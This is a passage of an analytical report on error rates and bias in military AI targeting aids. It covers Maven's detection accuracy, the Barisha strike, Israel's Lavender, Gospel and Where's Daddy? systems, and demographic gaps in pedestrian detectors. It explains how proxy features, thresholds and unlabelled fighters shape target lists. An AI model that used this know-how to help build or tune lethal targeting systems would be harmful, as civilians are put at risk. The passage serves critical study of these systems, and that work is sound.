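If the 25 per cent refers to the program's detections, a commander who received 100 of them would have expected about 10 mistakes but got 75. Simpson did not define the figure, though. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so the test can't show which change lowered the accuracy. The Military Times article later described the result as coming from "real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test of an experimental program. The test is now almost five years old and is no guide to the accuracy of current models, although the mechanism behind the result still exists.

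Simpson was more worried by the misplaced confidence than by the low accuracy. Part of the explanation lies in how many models compute their scores. With two labels and raw values *a* and *b*, the score for the first label is

score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The score depends only on the difference between the raw values. Values of 8.2 for "launcher" and 6.0 for "truck" give "launcher" a score of 0.90. So do values of 1.2 and −1.0, which might come from a water tanker that resembles neither label much. The score only compares the available labels with each other, so it doesn't show that an object is unfamiliar. Raising the threshold helps little with such objects, because wrong answers can score as high as right ones. Checking calibration on the old images won't reveal the problem either.

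Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he didn't think the Air Force should give up on such software. Better data does help. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson recalls that Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American targeting cell gathered more satellite images, pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find vehicles in the long column heading for Kyiv.

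That repair worked under favourable conditions, because the column consisted of tanks, which an annotator can recognise, on roads where few other vehicles looked like them. The Economist's review estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator cited by Defense One, says algorithms fail in new conditions when too many of their training images come from one vantage point and too few from others. Defense One notes that militaries may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind. Photographs of a street's rubble are also unavailable until the street has been bombed. Developers can generate artificial images to fill such gaps, but they have to know which images are missing.

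Success at detecting people can vary widely between places. According to the same review, models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The background may change comparably when a force moves from farmland into a city in the same country, or when it stays in a city whose buildings are being destroyed.

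### What the published Maven figures measure

In an early trial in the Middle East, apparently of Maven's software in 2017, computers correctly identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone about 60 per cent of the time, according to an account republished by UAS Vision. The figure rose to around 80 per cent after just over a week and a few software updates. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

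The two figures may come from different software and different places, but they could also describe the same detector. The 80 per cent may be a share of the objects in view, while the figure from Somalia is a share of the boxes the software drew.

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts uses Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the data, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data over-represented deserts, and Maven was less accurate in other terrain. Military Times reports that its accuracy dropped below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

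These figures alone don't justify returning to human analysts. If 1,000 military vehicles are spread over a region and analysts have time to search a tenth of it, they will find about 84, whereas software that covers the whole region will find 600. The software will also raise false alarms across the whole region, and the 60 per cent figure, if it measures sensitivity, doesn't show how many.

Manson's book gives a figure closer to what a commander would want. According to The Economist's review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after the US deployed it to support Ukraine. At that rate, a single pass over a city of 300 square kilometres would yield 3,000 false detections, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 50 hours to clear them. If every square kilometre also held two real military vehicles and the software found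 both, precision would be 17 per cent. The review doesn't give the threshold or the terrain. Maven's performance in a city could be better or worse than its Ukrainian average, though the clutter suggests worse.

Such errors matter more in some places than in others. Manson told Bateman that people in the Pentagon expect to accept a higher risk of error in a Pacific war than in a fight on land, and certainly higher than in a city full of civilians. At sea, a force might declare a zone, give commercial ships time to leave, and treat what remains as hostile. This raises the base rate of hostile ships before the software runs. A city can't be emptied in the same way, since some residents are too old, ill or frightened to leave.

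No newer accuracy figure from Maven's operations appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The agency has also begun to accredit imagery models against criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that one of the first two accredited models came from Maven. Vision models have improved a great deal since 2024, and current ones may well exceed the old 60 per cent figure, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether any gain holds in smoke and rubble.

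Detectors' weaknesses do less harm when the purpose is to find people to spare. The Economist's review describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. In this use, a false alarm causes a delay and perhaps a missed opportunity, so a staff can set the detection threshold very low, though it still can't treat a lack of detections as proof that nobody is there.

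### Barisha: the right label on a van full of labourers

Correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, as a strike in the village of Barisha in north-western Syria showed in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American sensors were pointed at it. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home. The survivor, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, said they had finished a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

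Manson first reported Maven's part in the event in her 2026 book, seven years after it happened. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but has never released the results.

This detection would count as a success in a benchmark because the software correctly marked a vehicle, but it could not show whether the men inside were a threat. The commander had some reason to worry about a vehicle moving at night so close to a raid. The public account doesn't include what other evidence he had or how long anyone watched the vehicle. The staff had overlooked it until Maven marked it, and somebody then had to decide what it was doing there, but it would go too far to say that the software caused the strike.

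Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who argued that the ten civilians killed in a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021 would still be alive if the project had put AI on drone feeds without delay. A detector might have picked out the children near the targeted car sooner. But the Americans had followed the car for hours and misidentified its driver, an error that a better detector would not have corrected.

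In the late 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) to help ground troops in cities tell hostile people from bystanders by gathering more evidence before anyone acted. In DARPA's illustration, a sensor detects a person approaching a base away from the usual footpaths. A drone broadcasts a warning, other sensors record how the person reacts, and a human supervisor receives a summary. This gives troops more time and evidence beyond the person's appearance, but the reaction is still a proxy for hostile intent. Someone who keeps walking may be deaf or may not understand the language, and someone who runs may simply be afraid of the drone. DARPA does not appear to have published error rates for the approach.

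## Inferring from data that a person is a fighter or a building is in military use

In Barisha, no image could show whether the men in the vehicle were fighters. Some aids are designed to infer whether someone is a fighter from records instead, such as who phones whom, which chat groups a person belongs to and where their phone is at night. These records seldom include direct proof that someone belongs to an armed group, so developers train a model on the records of known members and use it to rate everyone else by how similar their records are.

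Israel's Lavender is the best-documented example. Most public knowledge of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting systems. All six spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes their account.

### Who counts as a fighter

Training starts with a list of people already labelled as fighters, and the model cannot correct that list. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting, so many people dealt with it through ordinary jobs. A rescue worker phones colleagues at all hours and drives to places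 that have just been bombed. If he is labelled as a fighter, the model learns to associate that pattern with fighters and will give high ratings to other rescue workers outside the training data.

The boundary is hard to draw even with care. Another officer asked whether a person who helps Hamas without a salary, or a former member, should count. Each training example must be labelled yes or no, so someone on the team decides such cases, perhaps without noticing. A label such as "linked to Hamas" covers many more people than the military's own statement of the law, which covers members of Hamas's military wing and people who directly take part in hostilities.

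### Signs that stand in for membership

*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", explains how to build a "target machine". According to +972, its author commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. People choose the first features, and the machine later finds more by itself. The book doesn't mention Lavender, so nobody outside knows whether that system uses these features.

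How much a proxy reveals depends on how common it is among civilians, and war can change that within days. Suppose that in peacetime 60 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians change phones within half a year. A new phone multiplies the odds that its owner is a fighter by 12. If half of all civilians change phones during a war, a new phone multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but a model trained on the older records still multiplies them by 12. Address changes can mislead a model in the same way. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to UN figures in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

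Several proxies can also reflect a single fact. A man whose brother is in Hamas may live with him, belong to the same chat group and have hundreds of calls with him. If a system treats these as three independent signs, each multiplying the odds that the man is a fighter by five, it raises those odds 125-fold. A well-trained model can learn that the signs overlap, but only if its training data includes enough men who have brothers in Hamas and are not fighters themselves.

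The officers said Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives as operatives. They said it also marked people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

### Fighters nobody has labelled

Intelligence services know only some of an armed group's members. Everyone else is unlabelled and may be either a civilian or an unidentified fighter. Computer scientists call training on such data "learning from positive and unlabelled examples".

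The simplest method treats everyone without a label as a civilian. In the district of 100,000 adults with 1,000 fighters, suppose that intelligence knows 200 of them. The model then learns to estimate how likely a person is to be on the list of known fighters. If the 200 are a random selection of the 1,000, this is related to the quantity that a commander wants:

chance of being on the list = share of fighters already known × chance of being a fighter

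A man whose records give him a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter gets a score of 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The scores still rank people in the right order, and developers can recover the 90 per cent by dividing by 0.2. But they can only know that the share is 0.2 if they know the total number of fighters, which is usually one of the things they are trying to find out.

Known fighters are rarely a random sample of all fighters. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. A model trained mainly on commanders learns how commanders behave, so it may give a low rating to a recruit with one old phone and a high rating to a civilian contractor with three phones.

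Unlabelled fighters also distort testing. Suppose a model flags 500 unlabelled people as fighters, and 200 of them are. The correct number of false positives is 300, but a tester who assumes that all unlabelled people are civilians will record 500, and a staff that assumes the model has found 500 new fighters will record none. Finding the correct number requires new evidence about each person.

The most useful training examples are people and places that analysts looked at closely and rejected, because they resemble targets but are innocent. After the Gaza fighting of May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that Israel's Gospel system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the material its analysts rejected. The institute's vice president later said he hoped the military had fixed this.

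### From ratings to a list of names

In earlier wars, according to +972's sources, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence on each. In October 2023, after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. This made tens of thousands of people eligible for a list that had held a few dozen names, and the army turned to Lavender to identify them.

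The sources said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and that people above a threshold become potential targets. Four of them said that it marked as many as 37,000 people. B said that the number kept changing. On days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. At other times they defined an operative more broadly, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. A lower threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, while a broader definition can add non-fighters whose jobs are known with certainty.

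About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90 per cent of the results correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which used the same six interviews, adds that Unit 8200, the system's developer, did the sampling.

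For junior suspects, the sources said, the one remaining check on identity was that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. Listening to a voice was enough to confirm this. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that rate, which is one officer's estimate of his own work, checking 37,000 names would take only about 206 hours. The check could detect that an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother or son, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind.

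B. still defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument is serious because the people who would otherwise identify targets also make mistakes, but nobody has published an error rate for soldiers in that state to compare with Lavender's.

### What the 10 per cent measures

The reported 10 per cent is the share of marked people in the sample whom the checkers judged to be wrongly marked (one minus precision). It can't be a false-positive rate, though some press reports called it one. If Lavender had marked 10 per cent of the civilians among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, its list would have had more than 220,000 names, but it had 37,000. If 10 per cent of those were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, or about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's civilians.

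The estimate is also uncertain. If the sample had 400 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the estimate for the full list ranges from 2,600 to 4,800 people. The checkers worked for the unit that had built the system. If they relied on the same phone records as the model, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. Neither publication gives the threshold used when the checkers drew the sample, and a later list drawn at a lower threshold would have been less precise.

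It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine first describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" but later treats the 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. Those are different standards. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 names were correct, the list would contain 33,300 fighters, more than the pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members of Hamas's military wing cited by the Guardian. Those estimates may have been too low, and Lavender was also used to identify members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Even so, the system would have had to find a very large share of the fighters in Gaza. A broader definition, or lower precision on the longest list, would explain the numbers more easily.

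The figure doesn't include fighters whom Lavender missed or people who died because they were in the same building as a correctly marked man.

### The Israeli military's account

In its full reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies having the kind of system the officers described and says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It describes what the journalists call Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources so that analysts have current information on members of armed groups. It says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own, stricter directives, and that commanders must weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each strike. The IDF also "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of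 killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Space War quotes IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani as saying that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander.

The table sets several of the officers' claims beside the military's position.

| Claim | Who made it | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| As many as 37,000 people marked | Four anonymous officers | The database is not a list of operatives eligible for attack |
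| Civil defence workers in the training data | One anonymous source | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| About 20 seconds per review | One anonymous officer | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Two anonymous officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Family home bombed while the target was elsewhere | Three anonymous officers | Staff review targets before strikes |

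Much of the military's account is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An officer can break a rule that requires independent examination, or treat 20 seconds as enough to satisfy it. Elliott observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

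The real contradiction is over whether any software predicts who is a militant, and some evidence on this comes from outside the six interviews. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing a tool other than Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that covers every system of this type.

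### The Gospel and the use of a building

Evidence about how a building is used often comes from data about the people connected with it. In November 2023 +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, that the Gospel automatically recommended attacks on the homes of suspected operatives. If the suspicion about a person is wrong, the home is a wrong target too. The sources said that no military activity took place in most of these homes, so even a correct suspicion about a resident did not establish that the building was in military use.

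A loose definition is as harmful for buildings as it is for people. One source from earlier offensives said staff looked for high-rises in which they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. A former intelligence official said every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If having "something of Hamas" counted as military use, even a classifier that made no mistakes would mark every building there. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. The number of these that the Gospel proposed is not known.

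The military presents the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly from better intelligence. In its statement of 2 November 2023, a senior intelligence official said the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that an analyst receives each recommendation and decides whether to pass it on. In an early analysis, RUSI thought it unlikely that even the IDF had an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the press described.

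Even a simple system could still have changed how staff worked. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in 2021 the army's AI-based targeting division produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where staff used to produce 50 a year. A member of the division told +972 that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

### Where's Daddy? and the house at night

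To strike a person, an army must also know where he is. According to the officers, automated tools linked each marked man to a family home and tracked thousands of people at once. One tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a target entered his own house. The army preferred to attack targets at home because they were easier to find there. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the pace of attacks dropped.

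An alert can be wrong because somebody else has the man's phone, or it can be right at first but out of date by the time of the strike. In the later part of the investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted, an officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he and his family had moved to another house, and two other families with children were in the one that was bombed.

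The software that estimated how many civilians were in a house could also be wrong about individual houses when its total for the area was right. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so it counted five people in a house of ten if half had gone. Suppose a street has ten such houses, half of its 100 residents leave, and the other 50 shelter together in two of the houses. The software's total for the street is right, but it counts five people in every house, while two houses hold 25 each. Because of that estimate, a strike on either of the two would be allowed under a limit of five civilians per strike, which one officer said was in force for a time. The sources said that the army no longer watched homes to check these estimates, and one recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding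 in it.

Phone data doesn't solve the problem. In a question-and-answer paper on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that power cuts and damage to the telephone network made location data in Gaza less accurate. Analysts can't use such data to distinguish a family whose phones have run out of battery from one that has left.

### Three mistakes that multiply

A strike can fail to hit a fighter because the staff defined "fighter" too broadly, because the model misclassified someone under a sound definition, or because the staff identified a fighter correctly but linked him to the wrong phone or house. A better algorithm helps only with misclassification.

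Take a list of 1,000 marked people, with invented rates. The model is right about 90 per cent of them by the staff's own definition, which leaves 900. One in five of those are police or rescue workers whom a proper definition would exclude, which leaves 720 fighters. For 85 per cent of these, the phone and the house are right at the moment of the strike:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.612

Only 612 of the 1,000 strikes hit a fighter, although the staff could truthfully report that its model was 90 per cent accurate. This calculation holds even if the mistakes are not independent, because each rate applies only to the people left after the previous step. Raising the model's accuracy to 99 per cent would increase the share of strikes that hit a fighter to 67 per cent. Correcting the definition instead would increase it to about 77 per cent.

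### Evidence since 2024

The army could have measured some of these rates by checking who had died in each strike. It used to do so after attacks on individuals, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. But the officers said it dropped these checks for junior suspects to save time, and often didn't know whether it had killed the target himself. This fits RUSI's view that the evidence suggests the military used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

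Later studies mostly reanalyse the same testimony. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used for coercion, relies on the 10 per cent figure from 2024. The figures can also change as writers repeat them. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy says Lavender generated "at least" 37,000 recommendations, whereas +972 reported "as many as" that number.

Rehak (2026), in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, objects to the very idea of AI-enabled targeted killing, arguing that it hides the system's real purpose of producing civilian harm. The officers' testimony about permitted civilian deaths gives this some support, but it is better evidence of what commanders were willing to accept than of what the developers intended. The IDF denies both.

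As of October 2026, no official inquiry or outside body appears to have published an error rate for Lavender, Where's Daddy? or the Gospel. The only reported measurement is still the sample of several hundred names from October 2023, which the IDF has never published. Microsoft opened an inquiry after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and in September 2025 the company cut off some of the unit's services. That inquiry concerned Microsoft's terms of service rather than mistakes in targeting.

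## Bias: when errors fall more heavily on some groups

An aid is biased when its errors keep falling on the same kinds of people or places. Random errors can fall on anyone, and many disappear when new data arrives. The officers who described Lavender said that it wrongly marked police officers, rescue workers and relatives of militants. If a rescue worker's late-night calls raise his rating, an aid will probably flag him again, because he will keep making similar calls.

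Every aid is also designed to discriminate, because it must tell fighters from civilians and tanks from lorries. Some experts call this bias too, in a neutral sense. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) defines bias more narrowly, as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, who wrote the report, interviewed five experts and held a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks. The report explains how bias could cause harm but doesn't measure how often it does.

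Bias can lead an aid to mark civilians as targets or to overlook civilians near a target. For example, SIPRI warns that software that treats phone activity as a sign of civilian presence may miss people with little access to phones. A poor family could suffer both errors if the aid treated the father's prepaid phone card as a sign that he is a fighter and left his children, who have no phones, out of its estimate of civilians in the house.

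### Where bias comes from

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds: pre-existing, technical and emergent. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024), an article on the ICRC's blog, applies this scheme to military decision aids.

Pre-existing bias comes from assumptions people held before the system was built. Bode and Bhila give the example of an aid whose developers assume that any devout Muslim is an extremist. Other assumptions are harder to notice. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025, also on the ICRC's blog) describes an aid that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers commonly use them. An aid might also classify every group of armed men as a target, including men who are hunting or attending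 a festival. Training images can also introduce ethnic stereotypes. According to SIPRI, if the internet has more images of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on those images may be more likely to mark black people as threats.

Technical bias comes from the limits of a method or from developers' choices. One common form is class imbalance, in which a model recognises rare kinds of examples less well. If 50 of the 10,000 people in a set of training images use wheelchairs, a model that misses all 50 loses only half a percentage point of its overall score, so training does little to correct the problem. Similarly, a model trained mostly on pictures of fighters from one region may treat that region's ordinary clothing as a sign of being a fighter.

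Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting its developers didn't plan for, or when the setting changes. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent in a conflict. If a detector misses half of disabled people and a tenth of everyone else, its overall miss rate rises from 16 per cent before the war to 22 per cent during it, with no change to the software. Bode and Bhila also place automation bias, the human tendency to follow a machine's output, at this stage.

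Aids that interpret behaviour can also misjudge disabled people. SIPRI notes that an aid with little data on people with intellectual, psychosocial or sensory impairments may classify their shouting or failure to respond as hostile. Participants in SIPRI's workshop also considered software meant to recognise temporary command centres by their shape, layout and materials. They warned that it could mistake unfamiliar local architecture for a military site, or a religious gathering for enemy activity.

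### Men of military age

In many wars most fighters are men, so a model that takes sex into account will usually make fewer mistakes overall, but it will also misidentify civilian men as fighters more often.

The district of 100,000 adults used in earlier examples has 1,000 fighters. Let half of the adults be men, and let 950 of the fighters be men. The aid finds 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians, with the same rates for both sexes. Its developers then add sex to the data, and the staff keeps the same cut-off for the estimated chance that a person is a fighter. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as before, the results are roughly these:

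| | Without sex in the data | With sex in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian men flagged | 2,450 | 3,800 |
| Civilian women flagged | 2,500 | 370 |
| Male fighters found, of 950 | 855 | 887 |
| Female fighters found, of 50 | 45 | 34 |

The aid now flags over 50% more civilian men than before and misses 16 of the 50 female fighters, up from five. A developer who looks only at the totals will see an improvement, because the aid finds 21 more fighters and flags about 780 fewer civilians overall.

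In this example the developers know the true share of women among the fighters. But if intelligence staff have only ever looked for men, their records may contain no female fighters, and a model trained on them will rate any woman as almost certainly not a fighter. The officers who used Lavender said they checked that a target was male, which can only work against a group with no women in its ranks. The Kurdish forces that fought Islamic State in Syria had all-female units. SIPRI doesn't pursue the problem of missed female fighters because it considers this an operational risk, not a humanitarian one. But a force that discovers it has missed them may start to suspect women in general, with hardly any data for telling female fighters from other women.

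A military can define the group it suspects very loosely, as the United States has done. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* notes that officers routinely use the term "military-age male", but military doctrine doesn't define it. In unsecured areas of Afghanistan, soldiers could require any male between 15 and 70 to have a biometric scan. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

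That report was about counting the dead, and it is less clear whether the US also selected targets by sex. Boillot (2014), in *Sex and drone strikes*, sees some indications that it did but acknowledges that secrecy makes the criteria hard to establish. Shoker's *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* argues that the category weakened civilian protection, and points out that the drone programme left adolescent boys as well as men out of its count of civilian harm. Such a counting rule also hides the errors that would reveal the bias. If a strike kills one fighter and four male shopkeepers, the record shows five dead combatants and no false positives.

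Software can't reliably separate boys from men either. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reviews research on estimating age from faces and concludes that accuracy falls sharply for adolescents. In tests reported in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), Amazon's image-analysis service recognised a minor in 64 per cent of the images with children, even under the more cautious of two rules for interpreting its age estimates. It often failed when a child's face was hidden, and a drone overhead rarely has a clear view of faces.

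### Which civilians detectors miss

No armed force appears to have published a target-recognition aid's error rates by age, sex or disability. The closest measurements come from tests of detectors for self-driving cars, which also have to find people in city streets.

Researchers have known about the gap for children for years. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best methods it compared missed children more often than adults. Most of those methods are now obsolete. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors that use deep learning on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people independently labelled pedestrians by apparent age and sex, and one of the image sets already had labels for skin tone. The researchers then calculated the share of each group that the detectors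 missed. The averages across the eight detectors were:

| | All images | Night only |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 44.0% |

Each pair of figures comes from a different set of labelled pedestrians, so the figures are comparable only within a pair. The detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. The problem persisted in better detectors, and one of the two most accurate missed 5 per cent of adults and 27 per cent of children, a fivefold difference. The least accurate missed 45 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of children.

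Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the gap, because children fill smaller boxes in an image. Their overlap-based scoring rule may widen the gap, because it penalises position errors more heavily for small boxes. Brandao also points to the training data, which contains fewer children, and to the way children run, play and bend down.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Researchers usually cite *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) as evidence that detectors perform worse on darker-skinned pedestrians. Li and colleagues, however, found no significant difference on average, and three of their four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. In *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of labelled photographs, one detector found about 98 per cent of people in every age group when its boxes had to overlap the labelled ones by only half. But the "younger"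 group in *FACET* includes more than children, and the high rate suggests that the people were easy to see.

Newer detectors still miss some groups of people more often than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people who stood with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or separated legs. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21 points, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. The gaps remained when the researchers looked only at larger figures, so size alone doesn't explain them. In a damaged city, someone standing still in a queue for water, with their legs hidden by rubble, is therefore especially easy to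 miss.

Such gaps can also widen as the threshold rises. For the largest YOLOv12 model, the gap between the two leg positions was 4.6 points with no threshold and 15.7 points at a threshold of 0.75. A staff that sets a strict threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore leave more civilians uncounted, and the increase may be larger for some groups than for others.

Tests of detectors on disabled people are rarer. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) warned that detectors might fail on people with unusual postures or wheelchairs, but it was a research agenda, not an experiment. *PMMA* (2026) tested seven detectors on a set of images made to include people with mobility aids. The detectors did better on wheelchair users than on people with canes, whom they often confused with other pedestrians. This confusion does no harm if the aim is only to count people, but it could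 matter a great deal if a later model has to distinguish a cane from a rifle.

These percentages do not apply directly to a military aid. Car cameras film from street level, and Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, whereas a person in a drone image may cover ten pixels by six. Children will probably still be at a disadvantage, because their size will matter at least as much from the air. The other gaps could differ in size, and even in which group is worse off.

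These studies also measure only missed people. A pedestrian detector's false alarm is a box with no person in it, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues had no age or posture to record for it. When an aid wrongly marks someone as a fighter, the error concerns a real person, so such errors can be compared across groups. Tests of pedestrian detectors don't make that comparison. They can show which civilians a force may overlook near a target, but not who may be mistaken for the target.

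### When strikes become training data

Bias can grow if an aid's output becomes data for the next version. Bode and Bhila give the hypothetical example of an aid that repeatedly identifies people of a certain sex and appearance from one neighbourhood as suspects, and comes to treat everyone there who fits the description as a threat. No measured case of this in a military aid appears to be public.

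This bias can arise without anyone being prejudiced. A city's old town and its port might have equally many fighters, but intelligence staff happen to know of 60 in the old town and 40 in the port. If they divide their drone time in the same proportion, they find another 60 and 40 the following month, bringing the recorded totals to 120 and 80. The old town still appears to have 60 per cent of the fighters, and more months of searching this way won't correct the figure. If they instead send every drone to the district with more known fighters, the old town's apparent share rises to 80 per cent after one month and 87 per cent after two.

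Strikes can also add false labels to the training data. If staff record a strike as a success without establishing who died, the dead person is labelled a confirmed fighter. For example, a model might be trained on 200 correctly labelled fighters and then mark another 100 people, half of them civilians. If the force kills all 100 and records them as fighters, the strike records will show a precision of 100 per cent, and 50 of the 300 labels for the next model will be wrong. If many of those 50 were taxi drivers, the next model will rate other taxi drivers as more likely to be fighters.

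A review after each strike could stop this, provided that only independently confirmed identities became labels. The staff would also have to examine some people and places that the aid did not flag, since otherwise the data would never include the fighters it missed. Even retiring the aid may not be enough, because Bode and Bhila cite research showing that people can go on repeating a system's bias after they stop using it.

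### Equal precision, unequal risk

Suppose a force wants its aid to treat two districts equally. Each district has 100,000 adults. Fighters make up 1 per cent of the adults in the eastern district and 4 per cent in the western one. In both districts, the aid flags 80 per cent of the fighters, and half of the people it flags are fighters.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 4,000 |
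| Fighters flagged | 800 | 3,200 |
| Civilians | 99,000 | 96,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 800 | 3,200 |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 3.3% |

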